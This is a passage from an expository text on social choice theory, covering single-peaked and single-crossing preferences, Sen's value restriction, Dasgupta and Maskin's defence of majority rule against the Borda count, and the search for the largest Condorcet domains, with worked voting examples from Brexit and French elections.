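They are single-crossing in the order given and single-peaked only on the axis a to f and its reverse. Suppose that a, b, c, d, e and f also stand for positions on a line, increasing from left to right. Voter 1 prefers e to a and b to c, so this voter is to the right of the midpoint of a and e and to the left of the midpoint of b and c. Hence a + e < b + c. Similarly, voter 2 prefers d to c and a to f, which gives c + d < a + f, and voter 3 prefers f to b and d to e, which gives b + f < d + e. Adding the three inequalities makes the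 sum of all six positions smaller than itself, which is impossible, so no positions on a line can produce these rankings.

### Public schools with a private alternative

When a public service has a private substitute, voters' preferences may no longer be ordered by income. Suppose a town can spend 4, 8 or 12 thousand per household on its schools, and a rich family pays twice the average tax. The family can send its child to a private school, which it values at 15 thousand after fees, or to the public school, which it values at 5, 12 or 28 thousand at the three budgets respectively.

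| Town's spending | Family's tax | School it uses | Value of the school | Value minus tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8 | Private | 15 | 7 |
| 8 | 16 | Private | 15 | −1 |
| 12 | 24 | Public | 28 | 4 |

The family likes the middle budget least because it would pay for a better public school without using it. Its preferences are *double-peaked*, meaning they fall and then rise again as spending increases.

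Suppose there is also a poor family that needs its money for other things and ranks the budgets 4, 8, 12, and a middle-income family that ranks them 8, 12, 4. The poor and rich families both prefer 4 to each of the larger budgets, so 4 wins. The preference between 4 and 8 switches twice as income rises, so ordering the families by income does not give a single-crossing order. Placing the poor family between the middle-income and rich families does, and the poor family is then the representative voter.

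If the rich family valued the best public school at 32 thousand instead of 28, it would rank the budgets 12, 4, 8. Majority voting would then produce Condorcet's cycle, in which 4 beats 8, 8 beats 12, and 12 beats 4.

Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, analysed this problem for a whole population and found two cases, which depend on how the demand for quality compares with the tax cost of providing it as income rises. If richer users of the public service want less of it because of what they pay, the private option also lowers the spending that richer voters want. A majority choice then always exists, and the voter with the median income is decisive. If richer users want more of it, the pattern reverses at the top of the income range, where people leave the public service for the private option. A majority choice may then not exist. If one does, the poor and the rich want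 less spending, the middle want more, and the decisive voter earns less than the median, as in the example.

Preferences may also be single-crossing in income only within separate groups of voters, such as families with and without children. De Donder finds conditions under which a Condorcet winner exists in this case. Single-crossing within each group is not enough by itself, because the three voters in Condorcet's paradox satisfy it if each forms a group of one, and they have no Condorcet winner.

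### Preferring both extremes to a compromise

People can also have double-peaked preferences for non-financial reasons. *Do Something Politics and Double-Peaked Policy Preferences* reports national surveys in which many Americans preferred both a liberal and a conservative policy to a moderate status quo. They thought current policy dealt badly with a problem and wanted the government to do something about it. Such preferences were less common on issues where people disagreed about the goal, and became more common when events made a problem seem more serious.

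In late 2018, YouGov asked 20,910 people in Britain to rank three Brexit outcomes: remaining in the European Union, leaving under Theresa May's withdrawal deal, and leaving with no deal. Some people ranked the deal last, even though it looks like the middle option. They could be Remainers who preferred leaving with no deal to May's deal, or Leavers who preferred remaining to it. VoxEU's *Parliamentary Brexit endgame* calls members of parliament with such rankings "ultra" Remainers and Brexiteers.

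Excluding people who did not know, YouGov's model put Remain at 46 per cent of first choices and the deal and no deal at 27 per cent each. In two-way contests, Remain beat no deal by 52 to 48, the deal beat no deal by 65 to 35, and Remain and the deal tied at 50 each. These figures determine the share of voters with each of the six possible rankings. For example, the deal's support rises from 27 to 65 per cent when Remain drops out, so 38 of the 46 per cent who put Remain first must have put the deal second, and the other 8 put it last.

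| Ranking | Approximate share, per cent |
| --- | --- |
| Remain, deal, no deal | 38 |
| Remain, no deal, deal | 8 |
| Deal, Remain, no deal | 6 |
| Deal, no deal, Remain | 21 |
| No deal, deal, Remain | 23 |
| No deal, Remain, deal | 4 |

About 12 per cent put the deal last, and the other 88 per cent had single-peaked preferences with the deal in the middle. All six rankings occurred, more than the four that a single-crossing profile allows, so the electorate was neither single-peaked nor single-crossing. But there was no majority cycle, because leaving without a deal lost to both Remain and the deal. YouGov's unrounded figures put Remain ahead of the deal by a fraction of a point, well within the margin of error. In a Deltapoll survey that LSE (2019) discusses, the deal beat both alternatives.

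## A three-candidate presidential election: Sen's value restriction

The three main candidates in the French presidential election of 2002 were the conservative president Jacques Chirac, the Socialist prime minister Lionel Jospin and Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front. Le Pen narrowly beat Jospin to a place in the runoff, then lost to Chirac by 82 per cent to 18. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, report, without giving figures, that polls suggested nearly everybody ranked Le Pen either first or last of the three. If every voter had done so, a majority cycle would have been impossible, however they ranked Jospin and Chirac.

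An invented electorate of 100 voters shows why:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | a, b, c |
| 15 | a, c, b |
| 35 | b, c, a |
| 20 | c, b, a |

Candidate a is the polarizing one and has far more support than Le Pen had. On first choices, a leads with 45 votes to 35 for b and 20 for c. But the other 55 voters all put a last, so a loses to b and to c by 55 to 45. Since b beats c by 65 to 35, the majority ranking is b, c, a. A count of first choices would therefore elect a, who comes last in the majority ranking. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, see a milder case of this in 2017, when Le Pen's daughter Marine reached the runoff. The first round eliminated François Fillon, who would almost certainly have beaten her head to head.

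These preferences are not single-peaked, because each candidate is somebody's last choice. They are not single-crossing either, because the voters, like the members of the town committee, differ in two unrelated ways. Some like a and others don't, and each camp is divided over b and c. Yet the majority relation is transitive. Every voter who prefers a to b also prefers a to c, and vice versa, so a either beats both rivals or loses to both. The majority ranking therefore has a at the top or the bottom, and the vote between b and c determines the order of those two.

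### Never worst, never middle, never best

The election satisfies value restriction, a condition the economist Amartya Sen used in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (1966) to generalize several older ones. Every set of three alternatives must include one that no voter ranks worst of the three, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks best. Different sets may meet this requirement in different ways.

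If one of three alternatives is no voter's last choice, the voters' preferences over the three are single-peaked, with that alternative in the middle of the axis.

If one candidate is never in the middle, preferences over the three are *group-separable*, a condition that the economist Ken-ichi Inada introduced in 1964. Preferences are group-separable if any set of alternatives can be split into two groups so that each voter prefers everything in one group to everything in the other, though voters may disagree about which group is better. In the election, candidate a forms one group and b and c the other. As another example, suppose friends are choosing among two beach resorts and two mountain resorts, and each friend prefers both beaches to both mountains or the other way round. They may order the resorts within each kind freely, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 24 rankings are possible. Any three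 of the resorts include two of one kind, and nobody ranks the third between those two.

If one of the three alternatives is never best, preferences over them are *single-dipped*, or single-caved. Each voter has a least favourite point on an axis and likes alternatives more the further they lie from it on either side. For example, suppose a polluting plant could be built at kilometre 0, 4 or 10 along a road, and five households at kilometres 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 each want it as far away as possible.

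| Household at kilometre | Ranking of the sites |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10, 4, 0 |
| 3 | 10, 0, 4 |
| 4 | 10, 0, 4 |
| 6 | 0, 10, 4 |
| 9 | 0, 4, 10 |

Nobody ranks the middle site first. The site at kilometre 10 beats the one at 0 by three votes to two, and both beat the one at 4 by four to one. Turning a single-dipped ranking upside down gives a single-peaked one, so the majority relation is again transitive when the number of voters is odd. But the winner is always at one end of the axis. To beat both ends, a site in between would need a majority against each, and at least one voter would belong to both majorities. That voter would prefer the site to either end, which single-dipped preferences rule out.

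Sen's condition applies to three alternatives at a time, so it is weaker than a condition on the whole set, as Elsholtz and List (2005) point out in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*. Suppose one voter ranks four alternatives d, a, b, c and another ranks them d, c, b, a. Any three of these include one that neither voter ranks last among the three: d if it is included, and otherwise b. But no single axis makes both rankings single-peaked. Since a and c each come last once, they would have to be the two ends. Then b would lie between d and one of the ends, and one of the voters ranks b below both of those. This example refutes the claim, which Feld and Grofman (1986) call well known in *Partial single-peakedness*, that single-peakedness on every three alternatives guarantees a common axis for all of them.

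Single-crossing profiles are also value-restricted. Suppose the first voter in the line ranks three alternatives a, b, c. Each pair of alternatives can switch order only once along the line, so the later rankings must follow one of two routes towards c, b, a. Alternative b is never worst if they go through b, a, c and then b, c, a, and never best if they go through a, c, b and then c, a, b. In the income tax vote, nobody ranked the 25 per cent rate best.

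### Proof of Sen's theorem

Sen's theorem for strict rankings is that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are value-restricted, the majority relation is transitive. The proof by Elsholtz and List starts from the six rankings of three alternatives, which fall into two sets. In this table each ranking stands next to its reverse:

| Forward | Backward |
| --- | --- |
| a, b, c | c, b, a |
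| b, c, a | a, c, b |
| c, a, b | b, a, c |

As we saw with Condorcet's cycle, any two majorities share a voter. A cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a therefore requires all three forward rankings, and the opposite cycle requires all three backward rankings. Elsholtz and List show that each required ranking must also have more supporters than its reverse. In the first cycle, for instance, the majorities for a over b and for b over c add up to more than the whole electorate, so more voters belong to both majorities (ranking a, b, c) than to neither (ranking c, b, a).

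In each column, every alternative comes first once, second once and third once. If no voter ranks b in the middle, for example, then a, b, c is missing from the forward column and c, b, a from the backward one, so neither cycle can occur. Each of the nine such restrictions, one for each alternative and position, removes exactly one ranking from each column. Conversely, any ranking in one column agrees with any ranking in the other on the position of exactly one alternative. If no voter holds either ranking, then no voter puts that alternative in that position. A profile is therefore value-restricted exactly when, for every three alternatives, neither column is complete.

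With no ties and no cycles of three, the majority relation is transitive, as in the single-peaked case, so longer cycles are impossible too.

### Indifferent voters

Sen's original theorem allows voters to be indifferent. An alternative that ties with another then occupies two positions. For example, if a voter likes a and b equally and prefers both to c, then a and b each count as both best and middle. Sen calls a voter *concerned* with three alternatives unless the voter is indifferent among all of them. For every three alternatives, only the concerned voters have to satisfy value restriction, and there must be an odd number of them.

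An odd number of voters does not guarantee a consistent ranking if the number of concerned voters, those not indifferent among all the alternatives, is even. Mintz-Woo's *"A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions" by Amartya K. Sen* (2009) gives an example with three voters: one ranks the alternatives b, a, c, another ranks them a, c, b, and the third is indifferent among all three. Preferences are value-restricted because neither concerned voter ranks a worst. But the majority ranking is inconsistent, since b ties with both a and c while a beats c by two votes to none.

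Elsholtz and List instead assume that, for each pair of alternatives, the number of voters who are not indifferent is odd. This is easier to check than Sen's assumption and rules out ties directly, but it neither implies Sen's assumption nor follows from it. Dasgupta and Maskin dislike relying on odd numbers, since a group presumably has an odd number of members only half the time. They assume a very large electorate, in which an exact tie is unlikely.

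### Extremal restriction and limited agreement

When voters can be indifferent, majority rule can also be consistent even though value restriction fails. Suppose each voter approves of some alternatives, disapproves of the others and makes no finer distinctions. Then a's margin over b equals the number of voters who approve of a minus the number who approve of b. The majority relation therefore orders the alternatives by how many voters approve of them, so it is transitive for any number of voters. But if one voter approves only of a, another only of b and a third only of c, each alternative occupies every position, and value restriction fails.

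In 1969 Inada, and Sen together with the economist Prasanta Pattanaik, dealt with such cases by adding two further conditions. Barberà and Ehlers (2007), in *Free Triples, Large Indifference Classes and the Majority Rule*, state them for three alternatives as follows:

- *Extremal restriction*: if some voter strictly prefers x to y and y to z, then every voter who prefers z to x has the exact reverse ranking, z, y, x.
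- *Limited agreement*: for some two of the alternatives, x and y, no voter prefers y to x.

The approving and disapproving voters satisfy extremal restriction because none of them ranks three alternatives strictly. Limited agreement prevents cycles because any z that beats x also beats y. Everyone who prefers z to x also prefers z to y, and everyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z.

Sen and Pattanaik proved that a set of permitted rankings gives a transitive majority relation for every number of voters if and only if it satisfies extremal restriction on every three alternatives. With strict rankings, this allows only one ranking from each column of the table above, so there can be at most two different rankings of any three alternatives among the voters. The condition is this severe because it also covers even numbers of voters, where two rankings from the same column can produce ties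 that break transitivity, as they did in the committee of four.

Sen and Pattanaik also asked when every set of alternatives has at least a best one, a weak Condorcet winner. This requires only that every three alternatives satisfy value restriction, extremal restriction or limited agreement. Strict majority preferences are then transitive, though ties need not be. When rankings are strict, extremal restriction and limited agreement each imply value restriction, so the condition reduces to value restriction.

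The condition is "necessary" in the sense that if a set of permitted rankings violates it, some number of voters can hold those rankings in such a way that majority rule fails. Majority rule need not fail in every profile containing those rankings. In the British survey on Brexit, all six rankings of the outcomes occurred, but there was no cycle.

The conditions are also not necessary if we know how many voters there are and what each can distinguish. Barberà and Ehlers imagine a university department electing a chair from among its members, who are either theorists or applied researchers. Each member cares only whether the winner is that member, another theorist or another applied researcher, and may rank these possibilities in any order. If the department has an even number of members, strict majority preferences are always transitive, even though the permitted rankings can violate all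 three conditions. With an odd number they may not be transitive, whereas in Sen's theorem an odd number of voters helps ensure transitivity.

Authors use different names for these conditions. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, an early draft of their 2008 paper, use "limited agreement" for the French pattern, in which one alternative is never in the middle. They also say that Sen and Pattanaik call the absence of a complete column "extremal restriction". By the definitions above, both count as value restriction. The 100-voter election does not satisfy limited agreement in Sen and Pattanaik's sense, because for every pair of candidates, some voters prefer one and some the other.

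### Counting the voters behind each ranking

Value restriction depends only on which rankings occur, not on how many voters hold them, so a single unusual voter among millions can cause a violation. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen acknowledged that even the necessary and sufficient conditions are demanding and that many actual situations would easily violate them. For strict rankings, no weaker condition on which rankings occur can rule out cycles, because equal numbers of voters with the three rankings in a column produce one. Any weaker condition must also consider how many voters hold each ranking.

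Feld and Grofman start from the fact that two voters with opposite rankings cancel out in every pairwise vote. What matters is therefore each ranking's lead over its reverse. Let p be the lead of a, b, c over c, b, a, let q be the lead of b, c, a over a, c, b, and let r be the lead of c, a, b over b, a, c. A lead is negative if the reverse has more supporters. The majorities are then:

- a over b: p + r − q
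- b over c: p + q − r
- c over a: q + r − p

If all three majority margins are positive, there is a cycle. This happens exactly when each lead is smaller than the sum of the other two, so that p, q and r could be the sides of a triangle. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, the leads are 15, 17 and 8, so there is a cycle. A cycle in the other direction requires the leads of the three backward rankings to meet the same condition.

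There are thus two ways to avoid a cycle. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, call them *net value restriction* and *net preference majority*. The first holds if the rankings with more voters than their reverses are value-restricted, so that they do not fill a whole column. The second holds if one ranking's lead over its reverse exceeds the other two leads combined, and that ranking is then the majority ranking.

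To see how they work, suppose that seven of the 100 voters in the presidential election put candidate a in the middle:

| Forward ranking | Voters | Backward ranking | Voters | Forward lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 28 | c, b, a | 18 | 10 |
| b, c, a | 33 | a, c, b | 14 | 19 |
| c, a, b | 3 | b, a, c | 4 | −1 |

All six rankings occur, so Sen's condition fails. But the majority ranking is still b, c, a, since b beats a by 55 to 45 and c by 65 to 35, and c beats a by 54 to 46. Three rankings have more voters than their reverses: a, b, c; b, c, a; and b, a, c. None of them puts b last, so net value restriction holds. If one voter switches from b, a, c to c, a, b, then a, b, c leads its reverse by 10 votes; b, c, a leads by 19; and c, a, b leads by 1. Net value restriction now fails, but there is still no cycle, because 19 is more than 10 plus 1. With the first two leads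 unchanged, a cycle would require c, a, b to lead its reverse by more than nine votes.

Feld and Grofman conclude that consistent majorities need little agreement among voters. If most people's rankings were random, opposite rankings would nearly cancel, and a small group with coherent preferences would determine the result. The group would only have to be large enough to outweigh the imbalance left by chance. Among a million voters with random rankings, a ranking typically leads or trails its reverse by several hundred votes, which 10,000 like-minded voters, one per cent of the total, would easily outweigh.

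Regenwetter and colleagues show that when voters can be indifferent between candidates, neither net condition is any longer necessary for transitive majorities, and net value restriction guarantees transitivity only for strict majority preferences. In all four US National Election Studies surveys they examined, Sen's original condition failed but the majority relation was transitive.

*On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman, 2002) analyses a more extreme case, a German survey from 1976. Respondents had to rank the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats without ties, and all six rankings occurred. The majority ranking put the parties in that order, although only 8 per cent of respondents held it. The result was close, however. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 2,000 respondents, almost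 none of the samples had a cycle, but about 19 per cent failed to reproduce the majority winner.

Counting voters also helps with the French election, where a condition that holds for "nearly everybody" is not enough for Sen's theorem. In the runoff, 18 per cent of voters preferred Le Pen to Chirac. To beat Jospin with the same electorate, Le Pen would have needed more than 50 per cent, so more than 32 per cent of voters would have had to rank Chirac first, Le Pen second and Jospin third. According to the polls, very few voters ranked Le Pen in the middle. Le Pen would therefore almost certainly have lost to Jospin as well as to Chirac, and a candidate who loses to both rivals cannot be part of a cycle among the three.

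## Majority rule against the Borda count: Arrow's theorem on restricted domains

Of 100 voters, 60 rank three alternatives A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Majority rule picks A, which beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40. The Borda count, which Condorcet's rival Jean-Charles de Borda proposed, picks B. It gives an alternative two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place:

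| Alternative | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Every voter prefers B to C, so C cannot win. But B wins the Borda count only because C is running. If C drops out, A has 60 first places to B's 40 and wins under the Borda count too.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) use these rankings to show that the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. They use John Nash's version of this condition, which requires that a winner still win if some of the losing alternatives drop out. Arrow's version concerns changes in voters' rankings, and the Borda count can fail it too. If the 40 voters ranked B, A, C instead, A would have 160 points and B 140, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B.

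Majority rule compares alternatives in pairs, so it satisfies both versions. If voters may hold only the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, it also meets all of Arrow's other conditions except the unrestricted domain, provided the voters don't split 50–50. An even split produces ties that break transitivity, as in the committee of four.

### Should C matter?

Maskin, one of the two economists, has since defended the Borda count. In *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* (2024), he argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it rules out evidence of how strongly people feel. In the example, the 40 voters put C between B and A, which suggests that they much prefer B to A. The 60 put A and B next to each other, so their preference may be slight.

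Maskin proposes letting the group's comparison of two alternatives also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. On the unrestricted domain, the Borda count is the only continuous method that meets this weaker condition, treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally, and satisfies two other mild requirements.

The argument assumes that, before seeing the rankings, we have no reason to expect one alternative to be valued differently from another. This assumption is doubtful if people can choose what goes on the ballot. B's supporters could nominate C because everyone will rank it just below B, and we would then learn little from C's position about how strongly anyone feels.

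### Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem

If we keep independence, we can ask which voting rule works on the most domains. Dasgupta and Maskin require five properties:

- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y and x is available, y does not win.
- *Anonymity*: the result depends on how many voters hold each ranking, not on who holds it.
- *Neutrality*: if we relabel the alternatives, the winner changes label in the same way.
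- *Independence*: a winner still wins if losing alternatives drop out.
- *Generic decisiveness*: there is exactly one winner, except in special cases such as exact ties.

To make the last property precise, they treat the electorate as a continuum, so that only the shares of voters matter. A rule has the property if it picks a single winner from any set of alternatives, except when some pair of them splits the voters in one of a finite list of ratios. For majority rule, the only exceptional ratio is 1 to 1.

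A rule works on a domain, here a set of permitted strict rankings of at least three alternatives, if it has all five properties for every profile drawn from it. The theorem has two parts:

1. If any voting rule works on a domain, majority rule works on it too.
2. Suppose majority rule works on a domain, and another rule picks a different winner for some profile from that domain in which none of the other rule's exceptional ratios occurs. Then there is a domain on which majority rule works and the other rule does not.

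The condition in the second part excludes rules that agree with majority rule wherever it works and differ from it only where cycles are possible.

Dasgupta and Maskin also find exactly where three common rules work. Plurality rule, in the table, elects the alternative with the most first places.

| Rule | What must hold for every three alternatives | Most rankings of the three that can occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
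| Borda count | Everyone agrees which one is best, which is middle or which is worst | 2 |
| Plurality rule | One of them is nobody's favourite | 4 |
| Majority rule | Value restriction | 4 |

Plurality rule therefore works for the households that wanted a polluting plant as far away as possible, because none of them ranked the middle site first. It fails on the full single-peaked domain, where any alternative can be ranked first.

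The result depends on the choice of properties. Without anonymity, a dictatorship works on every domain. Without neutrality, a committee could keep the status quo unless everyone preferred a change. Dasgupta and Maskin show in an earlier version of the paper that a rule of this kind is then the most robust.

### Sketch of the proof

Majority rule always has the first four properties, so it can fail only by not producing a winner. When that happens, the domain contains three rankings that form a cycle: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, the three alternatives are symmetric, and no anonymous and neutral rule can single one out.

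This argument fails for a rule under which 2 to 1 is an exceptional ratio. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore divide the voters into n equal groups, choosing n so that no exceptional ratio can arise. Suppose first that an alternative preferred by n−1 groups beats one preferred by the remaining group. Let the first group rank the alternatives x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and all the others z, x, y. Then z beats x, since only the first group prefers x, and x beats y, since only the second group prefers y.

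Independence implies that an alternative that loses to another in a two-way vote cannot win the three-way vote, so z wins it. Then z must beat y in a two-way vote, although two groups prefer y. So two groups lose to n−2. If we let two groups rank y, z, x, the same reasoning shows that three groups lose, and so on until n−1 groups lose to one, which contradicts the starting assumption. Assuming instead that one group beats n−1 leads to a contradiction in the same way.

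For the second part, suppose a rule picks y over x although 60 per cent prefer x. Add a third alternative z, and let 40 per cent rank z, y, x, 20 per cent z, x, y, and 40 per cent x, z, y. Everyone prefers z to y, so y cannot win. Nor can x, because it would lose to y if z were removed. So z wins, and it also beats x in a two-way vote, where 60 per cent prefer z. The rule has therefore chosen the alternative preferred by 60 per cent in one two-way contest and by 40 per cent in the other, which a neutral rule cannot do. The full proof adds relabelled rankings so that neutrality applies, while keeping the domains free of cycles.

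### May's theorem and strategic voting

The classic argument for majority rule is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem for two alternatives. It shows that majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result, possibly a tie, and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if x is winning or tied and a voter moves in its favour, x wins. Anonymity and neutrality require a tie when both alternatives get the same number of votes. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for x then makes it win, and further votes for x cannot undo its victory.

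With two alternatives, plurality rule and the Borda count give the same result as majority rule, so May's theorem gives no grounds for choosing among the three. Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem provides such grounds, but only by restricting preferences.

In 2020 Dasgupta and Maskin added strategyproofness, including against groups of voters who misreport together. On any domain, a rule with this property and the other five must be majority rule. Suppose again that a rule picks y when 60 per cent prefer x. By neutrality, it picks x when 60 per cent prefer y. But then a third of those who prefer y could pretend to prefer x, which would recreate the first situation and make y win. The result still holds if only arbitrarily small groups can coordinate.

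Voters in a real election can also submit rankings from outside the domain, which may create a cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin propose choosing at random from the Smith set, the smallest set of alternatives that each beat every alternative outside it. They show that this extension of majority rule is strategyproof as long as voters' true preferences come from a cycle-free domain.

However, their definition treats a group as deterred if any of its members might get a worse outcome. Suppose 40 voters rank A, B, C, 25 rank B, C, A and 35 rank C, B, A. B is the Condorcet winner. If the 35 claim to rank C, A, B, they create a cycle, and each alternative wins with probability one third. Any of the 35 who care much more about getting C than about avoiding A may prefer this gamble to B.

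### Domains on which Arrow's conclusion survives

Under some natural restrictions on preferences, no rule satisfies unanimity, independence and nondictatorship. *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous* (Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite, 1979) shows this for groups ranking bundles of three or more public goods. It assumes that people always want more of each good, that small changes in amounts do not make preferences jump, and that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both.

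An example shows why these assumptions help so little. Take three bundles with the following units of parks, schools and roads: (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4). Someone who adds up the value of each unit will rank the bundles in the order they value a unit of each good, so all six rankings are possible. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to these three bundles alone and gives a dictator over them. The proof then extends the dictator's power through overlapping sets of bundles to all bundles.

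Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey many such results. They conclude that some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds for economic preferences, except when the alternatives lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. The results are more mixed if the group only needs to choose from a feasible set. Le Breton and Trannoy (1987), in *Measures of Inequality As an Aggregation of Individual Preferences about Income Distribution*, found that Arrow's conditions also rule out combining people's rankings of income distributions by inequality, even if everyone agrees that transferring income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality.

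### Other voting rules on a line

A one-dimensional electorate with a clear Condorcet winner can still elect someone else. The single transferable vote, used here to fill one post, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Suppose that L, M and R stand from left to right:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 32 | L, M, R |
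| 10 | M, L, R |
| 20 | M, R, L |
| 38 | R, M, L |

M would beat L by 68 to 32 and R by 62 to 38, but has only 30 first places and is eliminated first. R then beats L by 58 to 42. If three of L's supporters had stayed at home, L would have been eliminated first and M would have beaten R by 59 to 38, so by voting they helped to elect R, their last choice.

Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, finds that such opportunities are common. In some simulations of single-peaked and Euclidean preferences with nine alternatives, up to about 95 per cent of profiles contained a group that could have gained by abstaining. The rate was lower for single-crossing preferences. These figures count opportunities, which voters may not be able to recognize. Mohsin also proves that rules that choose the Condorcet winner are immune on single-peaked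 and single-crossing profiles, because if voters who prefer another alternative to the winner abstain, the winner's lead over that alternative grows.

Bloc voting, in which each person votes for as many candidates as there are seats, can also fail to elect the centre candidate. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (Calver, Pallan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 61 voters, two seats and candidates A to E from left to right. B and D win with 30 and 31 votes, while C gets 21, even though C would beat either winner head-to-head by 41 to 20.

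This cannot happen when there are at least half as many seats as candidates, because every winner then beats every loser. With five candidates and two seats, bloc voting chose the top two candidates in the majority ranking in 63 per cent of simulations with voters clustered around one centre, but in only 28 per cent of those with voters clustered around two. Electing B and D might be reasonable if the aim is to represent both sides, but not if it is to find the two candidates with the broadest support.

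### A topological condition

Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, replaces independence and neutrality with a condition on ties. If voters turn some strict preferences into ties, strict preferences in the group's ranking may also become ties, but none may be added or reversed. The Borda count with a fixed tie-breaking order can violate this condition. In Condorcet's cycle, all three alternatives have three points, and alphabetical tie-breaking ranks them A, B, C. If the first voter declares A and B equal, A, B and C have 2.5, 3.5 and 3 points, and A falls from first to last.

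The six strict rankings of three alternatives can be arranged around a circle so that neighbours differ by one swap, with the ranking in which the swapped alternatives tie placed between them. Fang proves that an anonymous rule that meets the condition on ties and respects unanimous rankings can exist only if every connected piece of the domain is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. The full circle is not contractible, but single-peakedness with B in the middle removes the part where B is last and leaves a contractible arc. Fang constructs a suitable rule on that arc by taking the median position.

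The condition is necessary, but nobody knows whether it is sufficient. It also differs from value restriction, because without ties the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle are three separate points, each of which is trivially contractible.

### Nobody can forbid preferences

A theorem about restricted domains may seem to assume away Arrow's problem, because people can hold preferences outside the domain whatever voting rule a constitution specifies.

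Dasgupta and Maskin reply that a restriction can be a prediction about how voters will rank the candidates, rather than a ban on other rankings. In the 2000 US presidential election, a supporter of the Democrat Al Gore might have ranked either Ralph Nader, who stood to Gore's left, or George W. Bush second, but was unlikely to rank Pat Buchanan, who stood to Bush's right, second. Whoever writes the constitution also does not need to know which restriction will hold, because majority rule will work if any rule does.

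This second reply is stronger, but it applies only if some restriction holds, and none held in the British survey on Brexit. When all six rankings of three alternatives are allowed, no rule has all five properties, so the theorem no longer favours majority rule. The case for majority rule then depends on how many voters hold each ranking, so Dasgupta and Maskin also appeal to evidence that actual elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner.

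## The search for the largest cycle-free sets of rankings

With three alternatives, voters can choose freely among four of the six rankings without risking a majority cycle. A fifth ranking would complete one of the two sets of three that produce cycles. With four alternatives, the largest cycle-free set contains nine of the 24 rankings. Single-peakedness allows eight, which one mathematician had conjectured was the maximum. Nobody knows the limit for more than eight alternatives, and computer searches were still finding larger sets in 2026.

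### Never conditions

A *Condorcet domain* is a set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle when an odd number of voters each choose a ranking from it. By Sen's theorem on value restriction, a set is a Condorcet domain exactly when its rankings satisfy at least one *never condition* for every three alternatives, such as "b is never last among a, b and c". Each triple has nine possible never conditions.

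One can therefore build a Condorcet domain by choosing a never condition for each triple and collecting all the rankings that obey these conditions. Each condition leaves four rankings of its triple, but it is hard to predict how the conditions will combine. *Condorcet Domains* (Puppe and Slinko, 2025) gives an example with four alternatives in which a is never last among a, b and c; b is never last among a, b and d; c is never last among a, c and d; and d is never last among b, c and d. No ranking obeys all four conditions, because the alternative ranked last overall is also last in every triple it belongs to.

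A Condorcet domain is *maximal* if adding any other ranking would make a cycle possible. It is *maximum* if no Condorcet domain on the same number of alternatives has more rankings. The two can be far apart. Consider these four rankings:

- a, b, c, d
- b, d, a, c
- c, a, d, b
- d, c, b, a

In this set of four rankings, any three alternatives appear in four different orders, the most that a Condorcet domain allows. Adding any of the other 20 rankings would give some triple a fifth order, so the set is maximal. Puppe and Slinko report that maximal domains of four rankings exist for any number of alternatives.

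### Fishburn's nine rankings

The American mathematician Peter Fishburn found a simple way to build large domains, the *alternating scheme*. The alternatives are numbered from 1 to n, and the rule for each triple concerns the alternative whose number lies between the other two. If that number is even, no ranking in the domain places the alternative first of the three, and if it is odd, none places it last. Under single-peakedness on the axis from 1 to n, no ranking places it last, whether its number is even or odd.

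With four alternatives, the scheme has four conditions: 2 is never first among 1, 2 and 3 or among 1, 2 and 4, and 3 is never last among 1, 3 and 4 or among 2, 3 and 4. We can count the rankings by their first alternative, writing 1324 for the ranking 1, 3, 2, 4:

| First | What the conditions require | Rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 is above 4 | 1234, 1324, 1342 |
| 2 | Impossible | None |
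| 3 | 2 is not the highest of 1, 2 and 4 | 3124, 3142, 3412, 3421 |
| 4 | 3 is second | 4312, 4321 |

That makes nine rankings, one more than single-peakedness allows. Apart from relabelling, this is the only Condorcet domain of nine rankings on four alternatives, and no larger one exists. But alternative 2 can no longer be anyone's favourite.

### A conjecture made twice

In 1978 Charles Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain on n alternatives has more than 2^(n−1) rankings, the number of single-peaked rankings. This was reasonable because other known kinds of domain had the same maximum size. However, Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush published a domain of nine rankings of four alternatives in 1980, and in 1984 Johnson and James Abello published counterexamples that exceeded the conjectured limit by a constant.

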